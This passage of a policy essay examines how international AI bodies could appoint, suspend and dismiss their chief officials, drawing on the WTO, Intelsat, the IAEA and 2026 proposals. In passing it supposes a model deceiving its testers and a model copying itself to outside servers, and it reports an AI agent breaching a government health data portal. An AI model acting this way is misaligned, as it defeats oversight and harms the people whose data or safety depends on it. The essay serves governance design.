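If ten votes were enough to reject the report, the probability of correcting the mistake would exceed 0.99. Sound reports would rarely be rejected. If each member independently voted to reject a sound report with a probability of 0.2, ten or more would do so about once in ten thousand cases. Governments do not vote independently, and a bloc of ten could still rescue a guilty official, but that is a large bloc and it would have to act in the open. For a council of fifteen, this rule is better than full reverse consensus. A council of two has no intermediate threshold, since either one member can lift the suspension or both must agree.

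The stricter version is workable at the WTO because a mistaken trade ruling usually costs money, and the loser can negotiate over compliance. By contrast, a mistaken suspension could leave an AI body under a new head in the middle of an emergency. A government that expected an unwelcome inspection might even send the inspector-general a forged message, hoping that a more cautious deputy would run the body for three months.

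Several limits would make this less attractive. Orders already in force should stay in force when the official who issued them is suspended, so that the suspension does not free the company concerned. Two investigators from different countries should have to sign the findings. Only listed kinds of misconduct should count, because otherwise an inspector-general who disagrees with a pause could call it an abuse of office. New findings on the same facts should not start a second suspension.

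Allowing cases to be referred to a larger body, as the sanctions committee's cases can be referred to the Security Council, would offer some protection against a captured inspector-general. Under MIRI's September draft, that body could be the yearly conference of all parties, meeting in special session. Overturning the suspension there should require a majority, and no member should have a veto. Otherwise, the official's protector would move the case there.

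### If nobody appoints the inspector-general

All of this depends on someone being in office to write the report. A government that could no longer block findings would have good reason to block the appointment of the person who makes them, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. The Ombudsperson's office has also been left vacant, though not because of a campaign against it. Catherine Marchi-Uhel, the second Ombudsperson, left in August 2017, and her successor did not start until July 2018. In between, nobody could complete applicants' cases, and the sixty-day period cannot start without a report.

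The simplest remedy is to let an inspector-general stay until a successor arrives. The treaty has to say so explicitly, because the Appellate Body let judges finish their cases after their terms had ended under its own working rules, and this became one of the American complaints. The extension also needs a limit, perhaps a year. Otherwise, a government that liked a timid inspector-general could keep one in office indefinitely by vetoing every replacement.

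After that, somebody else should make the appointment. At the WTO, if the two governments in a dispute cannot agree on panellists within twenty days, either can ask the director-general to choose them, and panels have kept forming while the Appellate Body has had no members. The director-general of an AI body could not make this appointment, because the appointee might have to investigate him or her. The body's treaty could instead give the task to the president of the International Court of Justice, or let the body's auditors nominate a candidate who takes office after sixty days unless every council member objects. The UN's oversight office could handle urgent complaints in the meantime, if it had agreed beforehand and had staff with clearance to read test logs.

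The inspector-general's budget needs the same protection as the appointment. In late 2019, while the last judges were finishing their terms, the United States agreed to the WTO's next budget only after the members sharply limited spending on the Appellate Body. A government that failed to block an inspector-general's appointment could limit the office's spending in the same way, unless the treaty carried the previous year's budget forward whenever the council could not agree on a new one.

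## Weighted votes in a multinational AI project: the Intelsat model

The United States could keep the WTO's appeal court empty, but it could not fill the seats alone. A member with more than half the votes in a body can both block decisions and make them alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States more than half the votes in a body that builds advanced AI.

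Forethought, a research organisation, uses Intelsat as its model for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat and also cast the largest vote on the committee that supervised the manager. The other members spent years getting Comsat replaced as manager by a director-general.

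### Nine founders and their shares

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making AI chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would pay for the project and receive equity:

- 52 per cent for the United States
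- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 23 per cent for countries and companies that buy in later
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal portions and half by population

Countries receive votes according to their equity, but companies with equity receive no votes. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment sits on a board of governors. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the goals the AI may have, deploying a model and amending the treaty.

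Members would need the body's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's drafts. A non-member would stay in good standing if it didn't exceed this limit without permission and didn't attack members. In return, it would get its equity, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI against its sovereignty. Non-members that break these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

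Forethought wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. Under its proposal, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two-thirds of the founding countries would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

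Forethought expects many details of the proposal to be wrong. It also worries that the project could be bureaucratic and could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would have. The notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* add that most of the world's population would be under-represented and that the United States might not accept the kill switches. They also report growing doubt about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might make AI safe.

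The draft treaty has no chief official. It leaves management to one or more contracted companies, much as Intelsat's members did in 1964.

### A manager that voted on its own instructions

Comsat began in February 1963 as a privately owned company with a mandate from Congress, according to COMSAT (1978). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that communications carriers and the public each held half its shares, and that the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* calls Comsat the dominant participant in the talks that created Intelsat. Comsat went on to manage Intelsat, so it had helped write the terms of its own supervision.

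Governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The text, in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), names Comsat as manager and puts it under a committee with weighted votes. Comsat also held the American share of those votes, which started at 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5. Most questions needed only a simple majority, so Comsat could outvote all the other members when the committee decided what instructions to give it as manager.

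Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches, contracts above $500,000 and Comsat's own pay, required 12.5 percentage points of the vote beyond Comsat's share. The other members held 39.9 points, so Comsat needed slightly less than a third of their votes. If the committee had not decided on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so they and Comsat could then overrule all of Europe.

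Comsat's pay had no such sixty-day rule, so members with more than 27.4 points could refuse it a raise indefinitely. This was the nearest thing they had to a penalty. Comsat had to open its books and give committee members whatever information they needed to do their job, but the main agreement contained no procedure for dismissing Comsat.

Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously. Comsat may have been quick to compromise, or the other members may have seen no point in forcing votes they would lose.

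### Getting Comsat out

The interim agreement committed governments to negotiate a permanent one, but it stayed in force until they finished. Comsat would keep its post if the talks failed, so delay suited it. Governments had aimed for new arrangements by January 1970, but these did not take effect until February 1973.

Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, later told an interviewer for COMSAT History that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States". Other members wanted to change this. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), a set of American government papers, records a European demand that neither one country alone nor the two or three largest together should be able to impose or prevent a decision. Some members wanted an international secretariat to manage the system. France suggested that Comsat keep the technical work while a secretariat took over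 policy and finance. Canada wanted an assembly of all members to appoint the manager for renewable terms.

Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not keep its veto permanently and considered trading it for a promise that Comsat would stay on as manager for some years. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it needed their votes in the international body that allocated radio frequencies, where each state had one vote.

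The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) created a Board of Governors, with about twenty seats for the larger investors and some others for groups of small ones. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. If the Board could not agree unanimously, it could decide a matter of substance with two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. A governor with 40 per cent could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but needed three allies to block the decision altogether.

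The United States probably gave up little in practice. Doyle and Miller had thought that preventing any two members from vetoing a decision together would do no serious harm, because at least two others would almost certainly refuse to overrule the United States.

Comsat received a six-year transitional contract. A secretary-general kept the Board informed about Comsat's work and could observe its major contract negotiations, but the agreement barred the secretary-general from taking part in them or supervising Comsat. A director-general was to take over by the end of 1976, and Comsat would then answer to the Board through the director-general until its contract ended in 1979.

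| | Comsat, 1964–1973 | Comsat under contract, 1973–1979 | Director-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could give instructions | The committee, usually by a majority that Comsat held alone | The Board, later through the director-general | The Board |
| Who could replace the manager | Nobody, without a new agreement | The contract expired after six years | The Board, for cause |
| Who could overrule the manager | On most questions, nobody without Comsat's own vote | The Board, even over American objections if all but three governors agreed | The Board, by the same rule |

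Until 1973, Comsat stayed unless governments agreed on something else. After that, its contract had an end date, so it would leave unless they agreed to keep it.

The Board appointed the director-general, and an Assembly in which each state had one vote had to confirm the choice. The Board could remove the director-general without the Assembly, so the smaller states had a say in the appointment but could not block a removal. Unlike the OPCW's treaty, Intelsat's provided for dismissal, but its article on the director-general did not define cause or require a hearing. The article also required the Board to name an acting head with full powers whenever the post was vacant. A similar rule would have helped the WTO when its top post fell vacant in 2020.

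### One removal vote with Forethought's shares

Suppose the AI project appoints a chief official to supervise its contractor, and the official ignores repeated warnings that a model is deceiving its testers. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include dismissing a chief official, so dismissal would presumably need a simple majority. The United States could then dismiss the official without any other member's support, or keep the official in office even if every other member objected.

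Making removal a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, would help less than it seems. The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity, but its share of the votes is larger because companies' equity carries no votes, and equity reserved for countries outside the project probably carries none until they buy it. Before any of them do, the founders hold 67 points of equity, and the United States' 52 points give it 78 per cent of the votes. It could take major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale.

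If countries bought all 23 points, 90 points would carry votes, and a two-thirds majority would require 60. The United States would need eight points beyond its own. China could supply them if it had bought at least eight, and the other eight founders, with 15 points between them, could not block the two countries.

Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement. The smaller founders should insist on it, because it matters more to them than anything else in the voting rules.

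The table below compares the rules when only the founders have invested. As with MIRI's drafts, each government is assumed to favour removing a failed official with probability 0.8 and a competent one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The last rule is Intelsat's "all but three governors" provision, adapted to a group of nine.

| Rule for removal | Failed official | Failed official, US certain to object | Failed official, one other founder certain to object | Competent official |
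|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of shares | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two-thirds of shares and six founders | 0.75 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.00004 |
| Consensus of founders | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | Practically 0 |
| Two-thirds of shares and six founders, or any seven founders | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.00004 |

Under a simple majority of shares, the United States alone decides the result. Also requiring six founders to agree lowers the chance of removing a failed official from 0.80 to 0.75, but it cuts the chance of dismissing a competent one from one in ten to about one in 23,000. A failed official is much less likely to be removed if the rule is consensus.

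Only the last rule works when the United States is protecting the official. It would let seven countries with less than 15 per cent of the equity dismiss the head of a project that the United States mostly pays for, and Washington might refuse to join on those terms. But the United States accepted a similar rule for Intelsat in 1971, when it depended less on its allies than it now does for AI chips. American allies would also hesitate to oppose Washington, so 0.50 is probably too high.

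Smaller members could apply pressure in other ways, but these are badly suited to a personnel dispute. Four founders could refuse to decrypt the model, and a government might use a kill switch, though the proposal doesn't make clear whether one government could do so alone. Either step would stop the whole project to punish one person. The smallest founder might not have a seat on the board. If the eight divided their 15 per cent by population, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent, below the 1 per cent needed for a seat.

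### Speed, and one government's official

Weighted voting is attractive because it always leaves someone able to make a decision. In the two-state council of MIRI's November draft, either member can keep a discredited official in office by objecting to their removal. In Forethought's project, only the United States could do that alone. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the interim agreement and covered every inhabited continent within five years. ITER, whose members must agree unanimously on their largest decisions, is still assembling its reactor after twenty years.

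The comparison makes weighted voting look more effective than it should, because satellites are much easier to build than fusion reactors, the United States had a long technical lead, and Comsat had already ordered the first satellite before the agreement. The sixty-day rule may have helped, since governments knew they could delay a launch by only two months. But Intelsat's committee, like the boards of the World Bank and the IMF, made most decisions without a contested vote, so its record is poor evidence of how contested votes would have gone.

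Weighted voting also makes responsibility clearer. If the United States can remove the chief official on its own, American legislators and voters know whom to blame for keeping a bad one. This greatly reduces the problem of many hands that Bovens describes.

But legislators in other countries lose nearly all their influence. The Bundestag could order Germany's governor to vote for dismissal, as it can bind a German vote in the ESM, but the order would change nothing if Washington disagreed. In practice the official would answer only to the American president's administration, and only Congress could hold that administration to account. During Intelsat's early years, American officials discussed instructing Comsat how to vote, so even having a private company between them and the committee gave other members little protection.

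Letting a simple majority remove the chief official is most dangerous when the official is doing the job well. If the White House asked for unrecorded access to a model that the members had not agreed to deploy, the official would refuse, because deployment is a major decision that needs a two-thirds vote. The United States could then appoint someone more obliging the next day, and the two-thirds rule would depend on that person's honesty. A project meant to stop one country from controlling superintelligence should not let that country dismiss the official who guards the model.

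The members could renegotiate later, as Intelsat's did. Forethought's treaty is also interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the allies a stronger bargaining position in the next round of negotiations. Forethought concedes that American dominance in AI might grow instead. If it did, the smaller founders would be asking for more power when the United States needed them least, so they should settle the removal rule before they join.

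### Owning the model as well as inspecting others

A body that owns its AI can in some ways hold its chief official to account more easily than an inspectorate can. It owns the test logs, so no company can withhold them as trade secrets. It can pause its training run without waiting for a government to enforce the order, at least while the host government cooperates. Under Forethought's draft, it also owns the models, so it could replace a contractor, although much of the knowledge would leave with the contractor's staff.

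However, its members have worse incentives. An inspectorate that pauses an American company's training run pleases that company's rivals, so some governments on the council have a reason to defend the order. But a pause in a jointly owned run costs every investor money. A bad test result also reflects on the chief official's own project, so the official has a reason to play it down, and so do the governments that should question the official.

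The body would also license its competitors. A member that wanted to train a model above the limit would need permission from an organisation whose profits depend on having no rival. Intelsat's members faced a milder version of this conflict. Under the 1971 agreement, a government planning separate satellites for international traffic had to consult the Assembly, which made a non-binding recommendation on whether they would do "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Each state had one vote in the Assembly, so the largest shareholders did not control its recommendations. An AI body could likewise remove licensing decisions from the chief official and from votes weighted by investment.

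Courts might be able to hear more cases against a body that sells access to its models, because the *Jam* ruling allows suits over commercial activity in the United States, where half of this body's data centres would be. Its members would therefore have to decide before signing how much immunity to give it. They could grant immunity for safety orders but not for sales.

The safest arrangement is probably to separate the two jobs. Intelsat's members eventually did something similar, for commercial reasons, when they privatised the satellite system in 2001. An intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, remained and had a contract with the company called the Public Services Agreement. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) shows that, more than twenty years later, governments were still working out what that relationship should be.

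An AI project could keep development and safety testing under one treaty but put a different official in charge of each. The head of development would answer to the investors, who would vote by weight. The head of safety testing would answer to the founders, who would have one vote each. This second official would control a separate budget and could halt a run without the developer's consent. The position should not be as weak as that of Intelsat's secretary-general, who could watch Comsat negotiate but could not intervene.

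Removal must also end the official's access to the project's models. Unlike the dismissed director of an inspectorate, the dismissed head of an AI project might still have working credentials for the most capable model in the world. The treaty should make those credentials lapse automatically on suspension, and people who do not report to the chief official should control the system that revokes them.

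## Frontier AI bodies proposed by governments, companies and scientists

Forethought's draft treaty fixes each founder's share of the votes. Most other proposals from 2026 are newspaper articles or joint statements written to persuade governments to create a body for frontier AI, and they leave its constitution for later. To judge whether the chief official would be accountable, a legislator would need to know who appoints and who can remove that official, how the members vote, who inspects the staff and what reports reach national legislatures.

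### A forum, a call and an agency

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice-president, said in May 2026 that the company would support a global body with China as a member. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum where governments, independent technical experts and others would set standards and analyse risks together. The forum would make AI available to countries and companies that take part and follow its rules. Altman also thought it could govern the AI companies, presumably including OpenAI. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question.

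In a "US-led" body, the United States might only chair the meetings, or it might choose the head, as it does by custom at the World Bank, or hold most of the votes, as Comsat did in Intelsat's early years. The difference would matter to a country accused of breaking the rules, because whoever upheld the accusation could cut its companies and hospitals off from the best models. If the United States both chose the head and controlled the votes, the accused country could appeal only to the government that chose the head.

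Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission, but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. The call does not create this institution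 or define the thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both, along with the answers to the five questions.

DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inside the UN, but wants to keep the form open so that nobody rejects it merely for belonging to the UN. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because they are more focused. Neither the G7 nor the G20 has a permanent secretariat. A G7 arrangement would have no chief official for members to hold accountable, but also nobody who could order a pause overnight.

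Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, worked on the UN advisory body that recommended the UN's present AI institutions. Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. The agency would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They list the weak accountability of AI companies among the reasons to create the agency, but they do not discuss how its head would be appointed or removed, how members would vote, who would inspect the staff or what information legislatures would receive.

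This is less serious than it would be for an inspectorate, since the agency could not order anybody to stop training. But its staff would hold secrets about dangerous models, and an official who leaked or hid one could do great harm. The proposed membership, which would start as a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, is also awkward. A minister answers to a parliament, while a company's delegate answers to an employer whose models the agency may be discussing. Chesterman and Hall want companies to take part without controlling the discussion, so the founding document should at least deny companies a vote on the choice or dismissal of the agency's head.

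Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former director-general of the OPCW, also appeal to experience in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that people have governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. The OPCW had dismissed Bustani eight years before Üzümcü took office. Its history supports the argument that inspections can work, but also shows how much trouble a treaty can cause if it provides for appointing a chief official but not for dismissing one.

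### What copying the IAEA would settle

Altman and Stubb both name the IAEA as a model. Its statute has usable rules for two of the five questions, appointment and voting. A board of 35 states appoints the director general for four years, and a conference of all members must approve the choice. Each state on the board has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most matters. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations, which any of the three opposing states could have blocked if the board had required consensus.

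The IAEA would be a poor model for dismissal. Its statute puts the director general under the board's authority but contains no procedure for removal, the same gap that governments and lawyers argued over in Bustani's case. Its internal oversight office reports to the director general, as the World Bank's investigators reported to Wolfowitz. National parliaments have no right to its reports and depend on what their governments pass on. An AI body could copy the majority vote, but it would need to add grounds for dismissal, a hearing and an inspector who reports to the board.

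It would also rely more heavily on its staff's honesty. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE points out, whereas companies train frontier models in data centres that outsiders rarely see inside. If few people can check an inspector's reading of a log, the council needs a way to check the inspector's honesty.

### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

The main emergency power of the institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call would be to convene a meeting. An official would first have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and could prevent the meeting by deciding that it had not. The institution may therefore need supervision even though its powers are weak.

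Suppose the treaty requires a meeting when a model manages to copy itself to an outside server in at least half of all attempts. Evaluators run the test 100 times and the model succeeds 48 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is

$$0.48 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{100}} \approx 0.38 \text{ to } 0.58$$

It is unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold. The chief official could report that it fell just short, order another 100 runs or ask for a harder version of the test. Each choice would be scientifically defensible, so an official who wanted to please the company's government would not need to falsify anything.

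A treaty can remove most of this discretion by fixing the number of runs beforehand and saying what happens in doubtful cases. If governments had to meet whenever the upper end of the interval reached one half, 48 successes would be enough to require a meeting. That rule would produce some unnecessary meetings, but they would do less harm than a missed warning. Any three members should also be able to call a meeting after reading the raw results. Otherwise a chief official who suppressed a finding would also control the only procedure for discussing it.

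### The UN's scientific panel

One new international AI body is already operating, but it can only advise. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members, whose term ends in February 2029, according to Minkara (2026). The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) explains that they serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and that no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

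The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at a UN meeting on AI governance open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This makes it fairly clear that the panel is responsible for the accuracy of its findings and governments for how they respond. But when the panel reports that methods of controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities, no member has to say whether the gap justifies a pause.

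An advisory body needs fewer procedures for dismissing its members than an inspectorate does. Governments can ignore a bad report, and a power to dismiss scientists for unwelcome findings would probably do more damage than a few poor scientists. The members therefore need secure terms. In return, the body needs to publish its evidence, record serious disagreements among its members and correct mistakes openly, so that outsiders can judge its work.

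Financial conflicts of interest are the harder problem, because unpaid members generally keep their other jobs, some of which are in the industry they assess. The panel should publish each member's employer, investments and research funding, and members with a stake in a finding should not draft it. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three others, who argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. A member who slants a finding mostly risks losing their reputation, which matters to scientists, and perhaps a second term.

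The panel also reports only once a year, which is reasonable for long-term policy but too slow for an alarm. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. Between annual reports, that length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) to 8 (2^(12/4)). If governments later let the panel's findings trigger an emergency order, its members would in practice exercise public power, and they would need the same rules on suspension, hearings and removal as a chief official.

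### Signatures by December 2026

None of these proposals for a new body appears to have produced a draft statute by December 2026. Chinese Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization went further, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, a very different role from ordering companies to stop training runs.

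Any parliament that has to ratify the signed agreement can examine its text. The German court's ruling on the European Stability Mechanism suggests that ratification is the best time to insist on access to documents and a procedure for removing the organisation's head. Legislators in countries that endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call have no comparable text to amend.

On 9 November governments, researchers and several large AI companies made further promises in Paris. According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls building safe AI a "common responsibility". A common responsibility is hard to enforce against anyone in particular. A Canadian member of parliament could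 make it more specific by asking which official receives the warnings and how many have arrived.

### The US–China dialogue

No international body can stop a training run in the United States or China unless that country agrees, and so far the two have preferred to deal with each other directly. At the end of a September 2026 summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

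US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

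Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent afterwards told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what those would be, said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*). It is not clear whether officials held a formal session of the dialogue in November.

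These talks have created no international official, so each government is accountable only at home. Congress can summon Bessent and ask what Trump promised, but it has no text to check his answer against. The National People's Congress is even less likely to press Xi for answers.

The incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. Those staff would be national civil servants. If their superiors hid an embarrassing incident, the other government could not punish anybody and might never learn of it. Each country's auditors could at least compare the incidents that companies reported with the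 alerts sent to the other government, and show the result to a legislative committee with security clearances.

A channel between two governments also excludes other countries. Australia, which said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, would have no right to an alert under the US–China arrangement. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

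### Too slow for AI?

AEI, an American think tank, argues that consensus-based bodies cannot keep up with such a fast-changing technology and would respond especially badly to an unforeseen crisis. It adds that the UN cannot enforce a decision if a leading AI power refuses to comply. The UN's talks on cyber security support the argument about speed. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and listed eleven norms of responsible conduct in 2015. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, observes that the norms are still voluntary and that attackers continue to hit critical infrastructure with impunity. The column nevertheless supports a UN role, provided the work has a deadline measured in months.

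Chesterman and Hall answer that a coalition can start without the reluctant powers, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They write that the United States and China should not hold up the process at the outset. A former chief of staff at the OECD writes in IPS Journal that governments can create an institution quickly when they want one. She cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shock of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering set up in 1989.

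Both replies concern how long it takes to found a body, but AEI's objection applies equally once the body exists and its council has to respond to an alarm within hours. Twenty enthusiastic governments might agree on a statute in six months and still spend six weeks arguing about one test log.

National governments can act faster than an international body. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which was back in service by early July. The department could do this because it did not have to consult other countries, which also meant that foreign customers had no say. An international body can gain some of that speed by letting its chief official issue an order first and having its council review it afterwards.

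The International Energy Agency's founding treaty of 1974 used this method. The agency's secretariat was to declare when members' oil supplies had fallen by 7 per cent, and members would then have to share oil unless their governments voted by a special majority to stop the scheme. Governments have never activated it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but they did agree in advance to be bound by the secretariat's finding on a subject as sensitive as fuel.

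For AI, the later review must also be able to reach a decision. If an order lapses unless approved by consensus, as emergency changes do under MIRI's November draft, the state whose company is affected can end it by objecting. IPS Journal describes a partial remedy from the OECD's convention against bribery. A technical body assesses how well each country enforces the rules, and governments adopt the assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country concerned cannot block it alone.

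Suppose that in a council of fifteen, the affected state always objects to a sound order and each of the other fourteen independently approves it with probability 0.95. Under full consensus, the order never stands. Under consensus minus one, which excludes the affected state, it stands with probability 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. If ten of the fourteen are enough, the probability is above 0.99. Under consensus minus one, a single loyal ally of the affected state can also block the order, and in a two-member council like that of MIRI's November draft, the rival state would be the sole judge. Excluding the affected state is sensible, but a large majority of the others should be able to decide.

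The states reviewing the order also have to send someone who understands it. According to the same IPS Journal article, the Basel Committee, which sets rules for banks, works because its members do much the same job in their own countries. AI has no such group of officials. In 2026 the US treasury secretary explained the talks with China, while the president's science adviser addressed the UN Security Council on AI. If a legislator asked why the American delegate had voted to keep a mistaken pause in force, each official might refer the question to the other. Before the treaty takes effect, each member state should name one minister to answer such questions, so that its legislature knows whom to summon.
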